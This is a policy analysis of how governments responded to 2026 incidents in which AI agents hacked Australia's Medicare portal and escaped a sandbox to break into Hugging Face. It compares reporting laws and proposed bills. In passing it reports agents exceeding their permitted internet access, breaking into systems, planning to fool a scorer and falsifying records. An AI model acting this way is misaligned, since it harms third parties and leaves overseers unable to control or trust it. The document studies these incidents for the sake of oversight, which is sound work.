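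On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack and wrote that it might have broken state consumer protection laws. They had more legal leverage than the House Democrats, because attorneys general can generally demand documents when they investigate such violations, and they can sue.

The attack on the myNetwork project occurred during testing by AISI, a British government body. AISI published an account within ten days and proposed actively monitoring future tests, which it said would have revealed the agents' behaviour sooner (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It has since added this monitoring on its own initiative. Most of the new rules elsewhere are written for companies that develop models, so they would do little to constrain a government tester or a contractor such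 as Irregular.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia has gone furthest towards a law written specifically in response to an incident. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending requested data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected the request, the agent broke in, read public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. This was a scope violation, because OpenAI had given the agent internet access for research and the agent used it to hack a website.

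The harm was minor, as ministers repeatedly said. They were angrier about how they found out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
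| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach to email the Australian government, which took another nine days to inform the prime minister. A duty to report breaches would therefore also need an office responsible for reading the reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

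Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on models that searched about 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search covered records going back to November 2025. Many of the incidents may be trivial, but the search began only after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI had not been looking for most of them before then.

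It is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. Hacking laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and no person intended this breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said a taskforce would examine what it means to gain unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). The federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

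A government review proposed a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The offence would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove a guilty mind behind the agent's actions, but they would have to show what steps were reasonable, and no agreed standard exists.

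The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, including one to consider criminal law reform. It also announced a new AI safety regulator. Under the plan, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
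- identify and manage serious risks
- let independent evaluators examine their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish a safety and security framework
- adapt as standards change.

Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* adds that the incidents would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This trigger is much wider than any in the American state laws. The government has not yet defined "rapidly", "serious risk" or "frontier AI company", or set penalties, and it does not expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

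A parliamentary committee added some detail in its final report, which made 46 recommendations. It wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through other countries' safety institutes. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains another proposal, under which regulators could not use a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but could still penalise it using evidence they gathered themselves. This seems sensible, because a company that finds a breach in old logs may be the only party that knows about it, and a fine based on its own report would give it a reason to search less carefully.

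Australia has also given its departments until March 2027 to list older systems with weaknesses an agent could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The Medicare portal was one such system, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

### Reporting rules in the United States and Europe

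California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law on frontier models' catastrophic risks. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

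- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

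New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state modelled the final version on California's law but shortened the deadline to 72 hours, and it has already opened registration for large developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company follows its safety framework between incidents, which a duty to report harm can't do.

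The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains one way to meet these duties. It requires every signatory to assess four specified risks, including loss of control and cyber offence.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
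|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, penalties since August 2026 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cyber breach |
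| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Covered, on California's pattern | Doubtful |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Unlike the states, the Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, a power that Constantin notes it has had since 2 August. Such an order would hurt a company commercially, but it would not switch off a research model running in an American data centre.

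California's rules cover the internal use of AI models more fully than the European Union's. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. The EU AI Act applies to models on the market, and its preamble leaves room to exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

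### The July break-in under each rule

Suppose all these rules had been fully in force in July 2026. The clearest date on which OpenAI learned of the break-in is 20 July, when it found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files. The deadlines would then have been as follows:

| Rule | Deadline if the incident qualifies | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 23 July | Probably not |
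| EU AI Act and Code | 25 July | Probably, because of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| California SB 53 | 4 August | Probably not |

Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, concluded on 27 July that the incident would not have triggered reporting requirements in California, New York or Illinois. He didn't explain why, but for California most of his reasoning can be inferred from the facts that nobody was killed or injured, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the model's weights were not exfiltrated.

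It is less clear whether the incident met California's fourth trigger, deception. Bailey wrote a month before OpenAI published its technical report and Wijk and colleagues described what the agents had done. Agents had planned to fool the scorer and had falsified some of their records. A regulator could have argued that the exception for tests did not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could have replied that its agents rarely tried to deceive people and that the scorer was part of the exercise, not one of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI also might not have recognised the deception until well after 20 July, which would have made the deadline later.

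Whether European rules required OpenAI to report the break-in depends on which model was involved. Most of the agents ran on the research model, which the Act may not cover, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the US government had cleared for broad release three days before the break-in. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe by then, it would probably have had to file an initial report within five days, because Sol had played a part in a serious cyber breach. The code also asks for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, so a second report to the AI Office could have been due by 22 August, four days before OpenAI published its full account.

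OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines would have passed. The rules would mainly have required OpenAI to send a formal report with specified contents to an authority that could ask questions. They would not have shortened the attack, because every deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, and OpenAI learned of this one a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

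A rule that covered near misses could have made more difference. If it had applied to what OpenAI's on-call staff found on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before agents got back onto the internet and 11 days before they broke into Hugging Face. Writing the report might also have prompted a fuller investigation. Australia's review recommends protections for companies that report near misses, while the American state laws mostly require reports only after injury or enormous damage.

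The Medicare breach is a better test of the deadlines, although it almost certainly would not have met the American criteria for reporting. If it had, a 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have required a report 26 days before OpenAI sent its email, and California's 15-day limit would have required one 14 days before.

### The bills in Congress

No US federal law specifically requires an AI company to report a loss of containment. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals to change federal oversight of frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December.

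| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

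The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would not by itself have affected the July research model, because OpenAI was not releasing it. The SAFE AI Act fits the incident much better. Under it, evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the decision to let the 27 June run continue, and Hugging Face could have sought compensation without proving that anyone meant to attack it. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

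The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. Ajeya Cotra expected agents to be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger life or the economy. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’ after an AI escaped* adds that developers of especially powerful systems would have to maintain the technical means to shut them down. This duty would probably help more than the power to order a shutdown, because the July attack was over by the time officials heard about it.

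Opponents of these proposals mainly object to the burden on industry. Trump said in August that lawmakers wanted to regulate AI companies "out of business", and Johnson wants safeguards "without smothering the whole marketplace with red tape". Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, evaluators would not need a licence, and the law would override some state rules. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

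The court test would be hard to meet for agents like those of July. On 8 July, nobody outside OpenAI knew they existed, and a prosecutor who saw the message board that week would have seen a disorganized group of agents trying to cheat on an exam. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies against sudden orders like the one that took Fable 5 off the market, but the standard of proof could be lower.

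Some campaigners don't think oversight of this kind is enough. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause the development of new models. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five companies under California's law against unfair business practices, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026).

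### International steps

The UN's scientific panel, which can advise governments but not bind them, presented its first report to the General Assembly in September. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, told the Hindustan Times that safeguards have to cover both an AI and the system around it, which for OpenAI would have included the package store as well as the model.

That month the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a declaration that goes further. It calls for international standards, compulsory tests before release, and laws to keep any system that fails the tests off the market. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had incidents while testing. Compulsory tests would mean more runs of highly capable models with their filters off, so a treaty requiring them would also need to specify how testers must contain the agents.

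The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Bailey writes that many of the experts he spoke to at first assumed a foreign government was behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, a quick message through the new channel could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an act of the US government. However, how quickly Washington could send that message would depend on how quickly the company responsible reported the incident.

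Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

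China also plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, its economic planning agency said on 3 November (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). These standards could cover training and internal tests, where OpenAI's trouble began. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It is a sign of official concern, but how much of that concern becomes duties for Chinese developers will depend on the legislation.

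India's central bank has taken a narrower approach. In June it published draft guidance under which the firms it regulates would classify models partly by how autonomous they are and be able to override, suspend or deactivate them. The rules would bind the organisations that use agents, and a bank could meet them even if the developer is abroad and outside the regulator's reach.

### Who can set limits and demand records

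None of the American or European rules sets a specific technical standard for containing an agent. California requires companies to write and follow a safety framework but lets them decide most of its contents. The restrictions OpenAI and Anthropic have placed on their tests since July are company policies, which they can change. A regulator could quite easily make a few of these measures legal requirements, such as monitors on every high-risk test, logs that agents can't alter and a named person with a duty to stop the run. A rule about internet access would be harder to write because some agents need the internet to do their work.

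Investigators also have no dependable way to find incidents that companies don't report. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but Medicare did not, and neither did the two companies that Anthropic managed to contact in July. Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from searches that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI ran on their own records and chose to publish.

Those records are hard to obtain even after an incident is public. OpenAI refused the House Democrats' request for logs. Wijk and colleagues saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them, and METR's access to Anthropic also depends on an agreement. A Republican committee chairman could issue a subpoena, and the state attorneys general could turn their request to preserve documents into a demand.

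The European Commission has the clearest powers. It can require a developer to hand over documents and give the Commission's evaluators access to a model, including its source code, and since August it has been able to fine companies that refuse. These powers cover GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI sells it in Europe, but they may not cover the research model that ran most of the July agents.
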